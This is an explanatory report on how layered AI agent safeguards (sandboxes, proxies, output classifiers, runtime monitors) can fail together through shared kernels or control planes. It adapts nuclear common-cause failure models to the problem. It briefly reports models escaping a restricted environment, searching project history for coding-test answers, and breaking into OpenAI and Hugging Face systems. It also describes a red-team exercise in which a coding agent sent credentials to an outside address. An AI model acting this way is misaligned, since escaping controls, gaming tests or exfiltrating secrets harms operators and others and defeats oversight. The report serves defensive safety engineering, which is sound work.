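# Common-mode failures in layered AI containment and monitoring

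## The four kinds of safeguard and the systems they run on

AI developers usually surround an AI agent with several safeguards: a check before the agent acts, limits on what its code can access, a filter on what it produces, and a monitor that records what it does. If one fails, another should catch what it missed. But safeguards are software that runs on other software, and two that look separate on a diagram may depend on the same operating system, network link or administrator account. A fault there can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure or, more loosely, a common-mode failure.

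The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can adapt to complex tasks, use tools and act on its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. Most current agents are built around a language model, which on its own only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into action. If the model writes a command to list the files in a folder, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. This loop repeats, sometimes for hours, until the task ends or someone stops it. The harness may run a bad command that a chatbot would only have displayed.

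### Why developers contain agents

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* traces the danger to three sources. A user may direct the agent to do harm, out of malice or carelessness. The model may take a harmful step that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a restricted environment to finish a task and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. An outsider may also attack the agent, for instance by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or file for the model to follow. Better models make fewer blunders, but they are also better at finding ways around a restriction that nobody thought to write down.

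AI agents need limits outside the model even if the model is trained to behave well. Rashidi (2026) explains why in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers. A well-intentioned model can still do damage if nothing around it limits its actions, and an attacker who hijacks a model gains nothing if the machine blocks the action. An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 supports this. A researcher tricked an employee into giving the company's coding agent, Claude Code, a routine-looking prompt with a hidden request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier looking for intruders had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have worked.

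One alternative is to ask a human to approve each step, as Claude Code did at first. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models being tested got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

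### Four kinds of safeguard

Verification is checking done before a run starts or an action goes ahead. For example, a harness can compare each command with a written policy and refuse whatever the policy forbids. Rashidi describes one such system, the Open Agent Passport, whose developers reported that a strict policy cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%. They said this result assumes that nobody has compromised the enforcement software itself. Much the same condition applies to every other safeguard here. Policies in everyday use are also much easier to bypass than that result suggests. Another team in Rashidi's survey tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public code repositories and found between 69.0% and 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

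Execution constraints limit what the agent's code can do, whatever the model's goal. A set of them is usually called a sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files, lets it write only inside the project folder, and blocks the network by default. These limits let Anthropic cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%. Many users seem to run agents without a sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% used one, but the respondents came from Prasakis's own professional and university circles, so the figure is only a rough signal.

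An output filter checks what the agent produces before it reaches a person or another system, then passes, alters or blocks it. Most are classifiers, which are models trained to recognise one sort of content. One might block a reply that contains instructions for growing a pathogen. Developers sometimes turn these filters off. For example, OpenAI runs some tests of hacking ability without its usual classifiers, because they would hide what the model can do.

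Runtime monitors watch the agent while it works and raise an alarm. OpenAI's newer monitors check a model's written reasoning and tool use for signs of deception or attempts to get around security. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. These monitors can't stop a run themselves, so the alert has to reach a person, and that person needs a working way to end the run.

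The boundaries between the four kinds of safeguard are loose. In one Claude Code mode, a classifier checks actions before they run and catches roughly 83% of those that overreach. This is verification, but the same classifier would be a monitor if it checked a log afterwards. Where each safeguard runs matters more for joint failure than which kind it is.

### Kernels, containers and control planes

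A process is a running program. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It allocates memory and processor time and controls access to disks and network hardware. A process can open a file or a network connection only by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel.

Linux offers programs a large number of system calls, and many programs never use most of them. A system-call filter specifies which calls the kernel should accept from a given process, and the kernel refuses the rest or kills the process. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, such filtering "isn't a sandbox". It shrinks the part of the kernel that a program can reach, leaving fewer places where a bug might help an attacker. The kernel runs the filter, so an attacker who takes over the kernel also controls the filter.

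Containers are the common way to keep workloads apart. The *Application Container Security Guide* from NIST, the US standards agency, classes them as a form of operating-system virtualization combined with software packaging. The kernel gives a group of processes its own view of the files, the network and other processes, so the container looks like a separate computer from inside. But ordinary containers on one machine all share that machine's kernel.

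A virtual machine has its own kernel, called the guest kernel. The hypervisor beneath it manages the guest operating systems and controls the flow of instructions between them and the hardware, according to NIST's *hypervisor* entry. An agent that takes over its guest kernel is still separated from the host by the hypervisor. Prasakis therefore rates containers as weaker isolation than small, stripped-down virtual machines, but does not extend that ranking to every method that relies on a shared kernel.

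Stronger isolation can make an agent harder to monitor. Anthropic's desktop product Claude Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, which confines the agent but also blocks the host's monitoring software from observing activity inside, and customers' security teams asked why. Administrators can fetch event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

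A network proxy is a program that relays traffic for other programs. An outbound proxy sits between an agent and the internet and forwards only requests to approved destinations. A log collector copies records from many containers into a central store, where staff can search them.

A cluster is a set of machines under common management. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture*, part of the manual for a widely used cluster system, describes a cluster as worker machines, which run the containers, and a control plane, which assigns containers to workers and starts replacements for missing containers. A small program on each worker, the kubelet, keeps the right containers running. Companies usually spread the control plane over several computers so that the cluster keeps working if one breaks. This gives little protection against a stolen administrator account, since all the copies accept the same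 account.

### An example deployment

Suppose a company uses an agent to fix bugs in its software. The model runs on separate servers, while the harness and all the code it executes run in a container on one worker machine. Before the container starts, the control plane checks the permissions it requests against company policy. While the container runs, the worker's kernel enforces its boundary and a system-call filter, whose settings Kubernetes can apply automatically. An outbound proxy allows traffic to only two destinations, the company's code repository and its internal copy of public software packages. An output classifier checks the agent's replies before a developer sees them. A host sensor on the worker looks for suspicious behaviour, such as a process gaining privileges it should not have, and a log collector sends the records to a central store. The proxy and the classifier run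 on other workers, but one cluster manages everything.

| Safeguard | Kind | Needs the agent's worker kernel? | Needs the cluster network? | Needs the control plane? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch check | Verification | No | No | Yes, to run the check |
| Container boundary | Execution constraint | Yes, to enforce it | No | Yes, to set permissions |
| System-call filter | Execution constraint | Yes, to run it | No | Yes, to apply its settings |
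| Outbound proxy | Execution constraint | In part, to steer traffic to it | Yes | Yes, to deploy and configure it |
| Output classifier | Output filter | No | Yes, to receive replies | Yes, to deploy and configure it |
| Host sensor | Runtime monitor | Yes, to see events | Yes, to send alerts | Yes, to install and configure it |
| Log collector | Runtime monitor | Yes, to read the records | Yes, to send them on | Yes, to install and configure it |

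All seven safeguards need the control plane, and four depend fully on the one kernel under the agent. The proxy's entry for that kernel is "in part" because the proxy runs on another machine, so an attacker who takes over the agent's worker has not taken over the proxy, but the rules that send the container's traffic to it may sit on the agent's worker. Whoever controls the kernel there can change those rules. The entry would be "no" if a firewall outside the worker accepted outgoing traffic only from the proxy.

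The table describes one layout, and small decisions about placement change it. In smaller clusters, the control plane and ordinary workloads sometimes run on the same machines, according to Kubernetes. A kernel flaw on such a machine could then expose the control plane too, and two columns of the table would become one. Moving the agent into a virtual machine adds separation, though perhaps less than one would hope. Claude Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. If the agent gained full control inside the machine, the two that operate outside the guest kernel would still work. The guest enforces the other four, which Anthropic deliberately kept minimal, relying mainly on the outer two.

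A shared component can still be strong. Attackers have been probing kernels and hypervisors for years, and Anthropic reports that the hypervisor and the system-call filter in its products have been dependable. The part that failed was a proxy the company had written itself. A developer who replaced a well-tested shared kernel with several home-made barriers to avoid sharing could easily end up less secure.

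### Defence in depth

Security engineers call the stacking of safeguards defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues describe it as layers of independent safeguards, arranged so that if one fails the others can still prevent harm. They draw the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where a hazard gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. Their example is infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together cut the risk substantially although none works every time.

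The case for layers is strong because no single layer stops everything. Anthropic reports that on one prompt injection benchmark, attackers succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.7 model in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went. The classifier that catches 83% of overreaching actions misses the other 17%, so another layer is needed to catch those.

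Whether layering gives this protection depends on whether the layers are independent. A badly fitting mask does not weaken a vaccine, but in the example deployment a single kernel flaw could open the container boundary, switch off the system-call filter, blind the host sensor and corrupt the records before the log collector copies them. A human attacker or a capable agent can also search for a way through all the layers, which germs do not do. Some of the layers that Bengio and colleagues have in mind, such as controls on the sale of materials for a biological weapon, do not depend on a kernel, but those controls do not help when the harm is a break-in at another company.

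Developers know about the assumption. OpenAI's research environment already controlled an agent's network access separately from its container before July 2026, and the company's technical report on the incident calls for controls that are "multiple, overlapping, and independent". It is harder to establish that a given set of controls is independent. Rashidi found that researchers test isolation methods and permission systems against attackers but almost never against one another on a shared benchmark, so there is much better evidence about how each safeguard fails alone than about how they fail together. The company with the bug-fixing agent could test all seven of its safeguards one at a time, pass every test, and still not know whether one exploit can defeat them all.

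## When one exploit can defeat every safeguard

Nuclear engineers face the same problem with pumps and generators, since one event can stop a machine and its backup together. Such failures have occurred in virtually every complex system that relies on backups, according to *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal Nuclear Safety. The note adds that "common-cause failure" has no standard definition.

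The most useful definition of common-cause failure for AI containment comes from NUREG/CR-5485, guidelines that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1998. NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) explains that such a failure needs both a root cause, which makes components liable to fail, and a coupling factor, which exposes several of them to that cause.

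The root cause of a failure is the most basic reason for it, which someone would have to correct to prevent a recurrence. Corrosion from damp air is what the NRC calls a proximate cause, or symptom, because it leaves open how the damp got in. Plant operators' failure reports often stop at the symptom. An AI developer could make the same mistake after a kernel exploit. Patching the flaw removes the immediate problem, but if the company is always months late with updates, the next flaw will expose the same machines.

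Coupling factors include shared design, manufacturing, maintenance, staff, operating procedures and surroundings. In the example deployment, the container boundary and the system-call filter share a kernel, while the proxy and the output classifier share a cluster manager and probably the engineers who configure them. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* cites a 1998 event at a US reactor as evidence that different machines can fail together through similar parts. The packing that seals a pump's shaft failed on both a motor-driven and a turbine-driven feedwater pump. However, the agency found no such event among these pumps from 2006 to 2020.

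Components that fail from a shared cause don't have to break in the same way. In one NRC example, a valve fails because a technician set one of its switches wrongly, and the underlying cause is poor control of written procedures. The same poor control could have left a second valve with badly fitted packing, so checking the second valve's switch would not rule out a related fault. The NRC also gives a backup no credit for passing a test after its twin has failed. In every accident that stops short of a meltdown, some equipment works, and if analysts treated those successes as certain, they would always calculate a meltdown risk of zero. By the same reasoning, a developer who sees one safeguard fail and another work has learned less about the second one's reliability than it might hope.

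The failures also don't have to be simultaneous. A US engineering standard requires only that they occur within a "short period of time", which analysts tie to how long the equipment has to keep working, for example 24 hours. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is the time from the first failure until the agent does harm or someone stops it.

### Common-mode failures, cascades and exploit chains

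The older term is common-mode failure. The NRC's 1975 reactor safety study applied it to any set of failures with a single initiating cause, "where cause is used in its broadest context". Later analysts treated fires and earthquakes separately, modeled shared support systems explicitly, and kept "common-cause failure" mainly for the remaining failures, such as those from shared design or maintenance. Under that narrow definition, a kernel that supports four safeguards is a shared support system, so its loss would not count as a common-cause failure. The definition used by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, is "multiple failures of components from shared root causes", which is wide enough to include the kernel. The wide definition suits AI containment better, since an attacker who takes over the kernel gains the same powers under either definition.

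| Term | Meaning | Example with the bug-fixing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Common-cause failure | One cause disables two or more safeguards | A kernel exploit opens the container boundary and blinds the host sensor |
| Common-mode failure | One cause disables them in the same way | Two copies of the output classifier pass the same harmful reply |
| Cascading failure | One failure brings about the next | A faulty log collector fills the worker's disk, and the host sensor then stops |
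| Single point of failure | A part whose loss is enough to stop a system working | All alerts to staff depend on one relay |
| Exploit chain | An attacker uses several flaws in turn, each to pass a different barrier | One flaw gets code out of the container and another gets its traffic past the proxy |
| Coincidence | Unrelated causes produce failures at about the same time | The classifier crashes on the day an engineer mistypes a proxy rule |

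A single point of failure is a feature of a design and may cause no harm for years, whereas the other terms describe events. One incident can fit several rows. If an attacker takes over a worker's kernel, disabling several safeguards at once, and then uses an administrator's password found there to switch off the proxy, the incident is a common-cause failure followed by a cascade.

A defender can break an exploit chain by fixing any one of its flaws, but in a common-cause failure, where a single exploit of a shared component is enough, fixing the other safeguards doesn't help. Coincidence is the hardest label to justify, because someone must have looked for a coupling factor and found none.

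### Three hard cases

Suppose the company runs two copies of its output classifier, and both have the same bug. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) study this problem in the digital controls of nuclear plants. They explain that software fails when an operating condition, called the trigger, activates a hidden defect. Identical copies share the defect, but they fail together only if the trigger reaches both.

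If two copies of a classifier share a bug and check the same reply one after the other, a reply that exploits the bug will get past both. This is a common-mode failure in the strict sense. If one copy checks the model's input and the other checks its output, they receive different text and may well not fail together. This is true even if the copies run on separate machines, so safeguards can have a common-cause failure without sharing a machine and without an attacker taking control of anything.

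A monitor whose software works but whose alerts pass through a seized machine is harder to classify. The NRC's risk models describe failures by function, such as a valve's failure to open. A monitor's function is to get a warning to someone who can act, so by that standard this monitor has failed. If the seized machine also enforced the container boundary, one exploit has removed both a barrier and a warning, which makes this a common-cause failure, though not a common-mode one. If the machine only relayed alerts, it was a single point of failure for the monitor, and the other safeguards may be unaffected. Any record the monitor kept itself would help investigators later, but not the staff on duty.

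In the third case, an attacker uses two flaws in the same product, one to get past a proxy's list of approved destinations and another to take over the machine that runs the proxy. This is an exploit chain if the attacker needed both, but the flaws may share a root cause. For example, the same hurried team may have written both pieces of code, with nobody reviewing either.

It is hard to know how far back to trace a cause. The NRC prefers broad descriptions because a narrow one can hide the danger to other equipment. For example, it prefers "inadequate test control" to poor testing after one set of bearings was installed. But if the description is broad enough, any two flaws have a common cause, since people wrote both. Someone who claims a common root cause should have specific evidence about the two flaws, such as the same missing check in each.

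### The argument for total failure

Let S be a component such as the kernel or the control plane. The argument that one exploit could defeat everything has three premises:

1. Every safeguard depends on S to enforce its rules or to see events.
2. Whoever controls S can change what each safeguard enforces or sees.
3. Nothing outside S stops or reveals the attack in time.

Therefore, one exploit that gives an attacker control of S defeats every safeguard.

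The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it does not show that such an exploit exists or how likely anyone is to find one. It also concerns control of S, not a breakdown of S. If the worker's kernel crashes, the safeguards on that worker stop, but so does the agent's code. An attacker who controls the kernel may be able to keep the code running without the safeguards.

#### Does every safeguard depend on S?

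Premise 1 is often false as stated, because some safeguards depend only partly on S. In the example deployment, the launch check finishes before the agent starts, so a later kernel exploit cannot affect it. Several safeguards need the control plane only for installation and configuration. A proxy that is already running can usually keep filtering traffic while the control plane is down.

A developer can test the premise that every safeguard depends on S by switching S off in a copy of the system and trying actions that each safeguard ought to block or record. If a safeguard stops working or lets everything through, it depends on S. If it still works, it does not depend on S from moment to moment. A system diagram is weaker evidence because it shows only the dependencies that somebody thought to draw.

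However, the proxy that kept working through the control plane's outage might not withstand a takeover. It may still accept new rules when the control plane returns, no matter who sends them. A defender of the argument could therefore widen premise 1 to include safeguards that take their settings from S, but the argument would then depend more on premise 2.

#### How much can an attacker do with S?

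An attacker may gain only limited control of S. Some exploits let an attacker read a kernel's memory but not change it, and a stolen administrator account may give access to only one project. Claude Cowork's two outer isolation mechanisms set a similar limit.

An attacker who has full control for only a few minutes, for instance because staff cancel a stolen password, may still have time to make a change that outlasts the access, such as creating another account.

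The best evidence for premise 2 would be a test in which someone with S's full powers changed or blinded each safeguard. After a real attack, investigators can look for altered rules or a sensor that stopped reporting. Evidence against the premise would be a safeguard that blocked the change, or a list of permissions showing that S had no authority over that safeguard. A lack of recorded changes proves little if S kept the records.

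#### Can anything outside S help in time?

The main objection to premise 3 is that records may already have left S. An attacker usually has to act before gaining control, while the safeguards are still working. If the log collector has sent records of those first steps to a central store, taking over the worker's kernel is not enough to alter or delete them. The attacker would also need access to the store, which might be easy if the same administrator account controls both.

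Those records help only if someone acts on them soon enough. Even if OpenAI meets its 30-minute target for alerts, an attack that does its damage in ten minutes could finish before a person looks. Something outside S, such as the intended victim's own defences, can also block the harm without any alert.

Investigators can check premise 3 by finding out when the first suspicious record reached a system outside S, when a person read it, when someone took effective action and when the harm occurred. If the action came before the harm, the premise was false in that incident. If the record arrived in time but nobody read it until after the harm, the attack was detectable but the premise still held. A developer can measure the same intervals in a drill before any incident.

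In the example deployment, no component clearly meets all three premises. The worker's kernel does not meet the first. The control plane comes closer, but what an attacker can do there depends on which account or program they have taken over. The argument is stronger for a small cluster where the control plane shares a machine with ordinary workloads.

### Losing prevention, detection or response

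The claim that an exploit defeats every safeguard combines the loss of three different abilities. Prevention is blocking a harmful action, and in the example it comes mainly from the container boundary, the system-call filter and the proxy. Detection is noticing that something has gone wrong. Response is acting on it, for instance by ending the run, cancelling a password or disconnecting a machine.

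A company that loses prevention but keeps detection and response has a chance to limit the damage. If it loses only detection, its barriers still work, but staff may not know when one fails. If it loses response, staff can't stop an attack even when an accurate alarm alerts them to it.

Different shared components put different abilities at risk. An attacker who seizes the worker's kernel can disable much of the prevention and detection on that machine, but staff may still be able to disconnect it from the network. An attacker who seizes the control plane may also block the command that ends the run. So an analyst should apply the three-premise argument to each ability separately.

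### The Browns Ferry fire

The standard engineering example of a common-cause failure is the fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975, which started while two reactors were at full power. Workers had added cables through a wall between the Unit 1 reactor building and the cable spreading room below the control room. They were using a candle to check a temporary seal for air leaks when the seal caught fire. NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Power Station* (1975) reports that the workers fought the flames on their side of the wall, apparently without realising that the draught was spreading the fire on the other side.

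The fire damaged about 1,600 cables, 628 of them related to safety, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It affected both of the plant's redundant sets of safety equipment. Woods, Salley and Nowlen write in *A Short History of Fire Safety Research* that all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems stopped working, as did many of Unit 2's. The coupling factor was location, since cables for both sets ran close enough together for one fire to reach them. A construction error had made this worse. According to a later NRC analysis, builders had put power cables from opposite safety sets in the same tray.

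The operators also lost some of their ability to detect and respond to trouble. Alarms indicated that emergency pumps were running, although another panel showed normal reactor conditions, and an operator switched the pumps off. Metal plates left from construction blocked the manual control for the carbon dioxide system in the cable spreading room, and staff apparently had to remove them before using it. They then waited hours to use water on the reactor building fire, partly because they feared short-circuiting vital equipment.

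Even so, neither reactor melted down. Operators lowered the pressure in Unit 1 and supplied water with a condensate booster pump, which was not part of the emergency cooling system. The water above the fuel fell from about 16 feet to about 4. Workers also rolled spools of cable across open ground to restore power to vital equipment (Lochbaum, 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*). One cause defeated all of Unit 1's emergency cooling, but premise 3 of the argument was false in this case because people and equipment outside that system prevented the harm in time.

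This is only modest reassurance for AI developers. Woods and colleagues point out that the operators had to rely on untested recovery actions. An attacker, unlike a fire, might also have disabled the booster pump first. To avoid depending on improvisation again, the NRC issued rules in 1980 for protecting redundant safety equipment from a single fire, and required a remote shutdown station physically and electrically independent of the main control room.

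## How dependence changes the odds

To work out how often all seven of its safeguards fail at once, the company with the bug-fixing agent needs to know the failure rate of each and to know, or assume, how the failures are related. Even with only four safeguards, changing that assumption can change the answer a thousandfold.

### The product rule and the bounds

Two safeguards fail independently if the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails. The chance that both fail is then the product of their separate failure rates, and the same rule covers any number of safeguards:

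P(all fail) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of the techniques add nothing. Dung and Mai were writing about ways to make models behave well, but the same arithmetic applies to sandboxes and monitors. They knew of no earlier work devoted to whether AI safety techniques share failure modes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of AI security, that everyone recommends layers without saying what a layer is worth.

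The rule that always holds, for two safeguards A and B, is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

The product rule uses layer B's ordinary failure rate in place of its failure rate when layer A has already failed. Having a backup doesn't show that this substitution is safe, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out for software that AI models write and check. In a lecture on nuclear risk, Zio (2025) warns that leaving dependent failures out of the calculation grossly underestimates the risk.

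If nobody knows how the failures are related, the separate rates still set limits:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ the smallest of the pᵢ

The chance that all the safeguards fail together cannot exceed the failure rate of the best one. It can be as low as zero when failure rates are small, since the safeguards might fail on entirely different attacks. The minimum rises above zero only when the rates are so high that failures have to overlap. For example, two safeguards that each fail 60% of the time must fail together at least 20% of the time. If four safeguards each fail one time in ten, the chance that all four fail together could be anywhere from zero to one in ten. The product rule gives 1 in 10,000, which is very close to the optimistic end of that range.

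In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) compared the product rule with data on software that reviews an agent's proposed actions. One reviewer was a fixed set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that a reviewer should have blocked. The fixed rules missed 13.4% of them and one judge missed 10.5%. If those failures were independent, about 1.4% of the actions would have got past both, and 1.3% did. Two judges also missed 10.5% each, so independent failures would have let 1.1% past both, but 5.2% got through. When one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time.

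The good result for the rules and the judge is based on only seven joint misses, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.5% to 2.6%. The result for the two judges is better supported, and it is a warning for anyone who plans to strengthen a monitor by adding a second model to check the first.

Yang also found that improving one safeguard can leave the group no better. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, on a stricter count that treats referral to a human as a miss. But when Yang combined the rules with any three of the judges, the same actions got through as before, because the judges were already catching whatever the new rules caught.

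### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers needed an estimate between full independence and perfect correlation. The NRC's 1975 reactor safety study put numbers on common-mode failures, but Joel Yellin of the Rand Corporation called the validity of its procedure "extremely weak". Stott, Britton and colleagues report this criticism in *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, a paper on NASA's use of these methods, and credit the simplest replacement, the beta-factor model, to Fleming in 1975.

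Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with the rest of its group. If Q is the component's total chance of failure, then βQ is the shared part and (1 − β)Q is the part that affects that component alone. All n components fail if the shared cause occurs or if n separate failures happen to coincide:

P(all fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

The formula is approximate because it double-counts the rare cases in which a shared failure occurs and every component also fails independently. Adding components rapidly shrinks the term on the right, but the shared term, βQ, does not depend on n, so the chance that all the safeguards fail is at least βQ however many a developer adds to the same platform.

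Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that four safeguards run on one platform and each fails 1 time in 10. If they fail independently, all four fail together 1 time in 10,000. If beta is 0.1, a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables all four. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.01, and each safeguard fails separately with a probability of 0.09. The chance that all four fail is 0.01 + 0.09⁴, or about 1 in 100, and more than 99% of that comes from the shared cause.

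Adding a fifth safeguard on the same platform lowers the chance of total failure by less than 1%, to 0.01 + 0.09⁵. If the developer instead keeps four safeguards but moves one to a separate platform, where it fails independently of the others, the chance that all four fail becomes 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.09³), or about 1 in 930. This makes total failure about nine times rarer than with all four on the same platform.

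| Beta | Four on one platform | Five on one platform | Three on the platform, one elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 480 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 930 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

A beta of 0.001 doubles the chance of total failure compared with layers that fail independently. So a developer who multiplies four test results and reports a 1 in 10,000 chance of total failure is in effect claiming that fewer than one failure in a thousand has a shared cause. Supporting that claim would take thousands of recorded failures.

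The benefit of moving a safeguard to another machine depends on how separate it is from the platform. Suppose half of the events that defeat the platform also defeat the safeguard, perhaps because one administrator password opens both machines. The chance of total failure is then about 1 in 200, which is better than 1 in 100 but much worse than 1 in 930.

The beta-factor model also has a flaw that matters for software. It makes the shared part proportional to each safeguard's own failure rate. If the developer improves all four safeguards so that each fails 1 time in 20, the formula halves the shared part as well. But a more accurate classifier does not make the kernel underneath it harder to exploit. If the shared part stays at 0.01, the chance of total failure stays at about 1 in 100 despite the improvements.

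### Estimates from nuclear plants

In the beta-factor model, a shared cause always disables the entire group. This is reasonable for a pair, but *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, reports that for larger groups it makes systems look less reliable than they have proved in practice. The review found 20 versions of the model.

The NRC now uses the alpha-factor model, which allows for partial losses. Each alpha is the fraction of failure events in a group of m components that disable exactly k of them:

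αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Here nₖ is the number of recorded events in which k components failed. In the US averages for groups of three, about 981 of every 1,000 failure events disable one component, 14 disable two and 5 disable all three.

Idaho National Laboratory makes these estimates for the NRC from plants' failure reports. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) counts only failures within one system at one plant, and excludes those that began with a breakdown of equipment outside the group. Analysts give partial events fractional scores. Three components that were degraded but still working, for example, might be scored as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double and 0.01 of a triple. Two analysts check each event, then a risk analyst and outside experts review the results. Even so, *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha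 Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) acknowledges that identifying these events still depends on engineering judgement.

The general estimate is that about 2% of failure events in a pair of components disable both, down from 4% in older data. For a pair, this fraction serves as beta. About 0.5% of events disable all the components in a group of three, and about 0.25% in a group of four. The fraction is much higher for some equipment, such as the moving screens that keep debris out of a plant's water intakes. When extreme conditions clog these screens, about 15% of failure events in a pair disable both, which makes sense because a mass of sea grass can reach every screen at once.

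These values will probably change soon. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an update planned for 2026, with data from 2011 to 2025 and separate starting estimates for pumps, valves, generators and other types of equipment. The main difficulty is that there are few recent failures to estimate from. US plants recorded 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. Because these events are rare, countries pool their records (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*).

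NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) includes a worked example with three emergency diesel generators, any one of which can supply the plant. Each has a 2.7% chance of failing while it runs. By the product rule, all three would fail about 1 time in 52,000. Shared causes add about 1 in 9,500, mostly from events that stop all three generators at once. The rest comes from a shared failure of two generators that coincides with a separate failure of the third. With shared causes included, the plant would lose all three about 1 time in 8,100, more than six times as often as the product rule predicts, even though about 98% of failure events involve only one generator.

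The handbook then gives the odds when one generator is already out of action. If it broke down, the chance that shared causes leave the plant with no generators rises to about 1 in 256, compared with about 1 in 4,000 if staff had taken it out for planned maintenance. The chances differ because a breakdown is evidence that a shared cause may be at work. By the same reasoning, an agent's escape from its sandbox should make an AI developer much more suspicious of the remaining safeguards than a planned shutdown of the sandbox would.

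### No measured beta for AI safeguards

Nobody appears to have published a measured beta for AI safeguards that share a kernel, a proxy or a control plane. The worked example assumes a value of 0.1, which is five times the general nuclear estimate for a pair but lower than the estimate for clogged screens.

Yang's data on action reviewers come closest. Fitting the beta-factor formula to the two judges gives a beta of about 0.46. This figure reflects the judges' tendency to misjudge the same actions. It is not a beta for a shared platform, because the experiment did not involve taking over any component. Depending on the method of analysis, Yang attributes 31.8% to 61.8% of the link between judges to some actions being harder for all of them. The cause of the rest is unclear.

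Using nuclear plants' common-mode failure parameters for AI monitors would be hard to defend. Stott and colleagues warn against applying these parameters to spacecraft without adjustment, partly because the calculation depends on whether a plant tests its components all together or at staggered times. The plants also differ from one another in design and maintenance. AI monitors have even less in common with plant equipment such as diesel generators than spacecraft do.

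Even the nuclear industry has little evidence about how often failures in digital equipment share a cause. NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, published in June 2026, identified 636 possible digital failures in an industry database covering 1997 to 2023. Software played a part in 178 of them. The cause was unknown in 61% of those 178, so nobody can work out what fraction of the causes were shared.

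Some engineers set beta by checklist instead. Experts score a system on factors such as physical separation, similarity of parts, complexity and staff training, and a formula converts the scores into a beta. Govardhan Rao and colleagues describe several of these methods, including ones based on IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems. An AI developer could fill in such a checklist today, and doing so might well expose a forgotten dependency. But the resulting beta would be an expert opinion, converted with a formula that other industries designed for their own equipment.

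The NRC had no estimates for common-cause failures that affect more than one reactor at the same site. In a preliminary review of 341 events, its staff found that about 10% involved similar components at different reactors. In its handbook, the NRC therefore tells analysts to multiply the usual parameters by 0.1 until better estimates are available, and recommends checking how much their conclusions depend on that choice. A developer who has to assume a beta could at least do the same and publish results for a range of values.

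### Minimal cut sets

An analyst who knows that several safeguards share a kernel can model the kernel separately instead of including it in a beta factor. The NRC tells analysts to model known shared equipment explicitly. If several relief valves run on one power supply, for instance, the supply should have its own entry in the model. Ma and colleagues give similar advice for digital systems that control several pieces of equipment.

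Analysts do this by listing minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is just enough to cause an unwanted outcome: leave out any one of them and the outcome does not occur. Stott and colleagues use the example of a system that needs two of its three components, A, B and C. If every failure is separate, the minimal cut sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. Shared causes add four more sets with one element each, namely a shared failure of each of the three pairs and a shared failure of all three components. The chance that the system fails is then

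P ≈ 3Q₁² + 3Q₂ + Q₃

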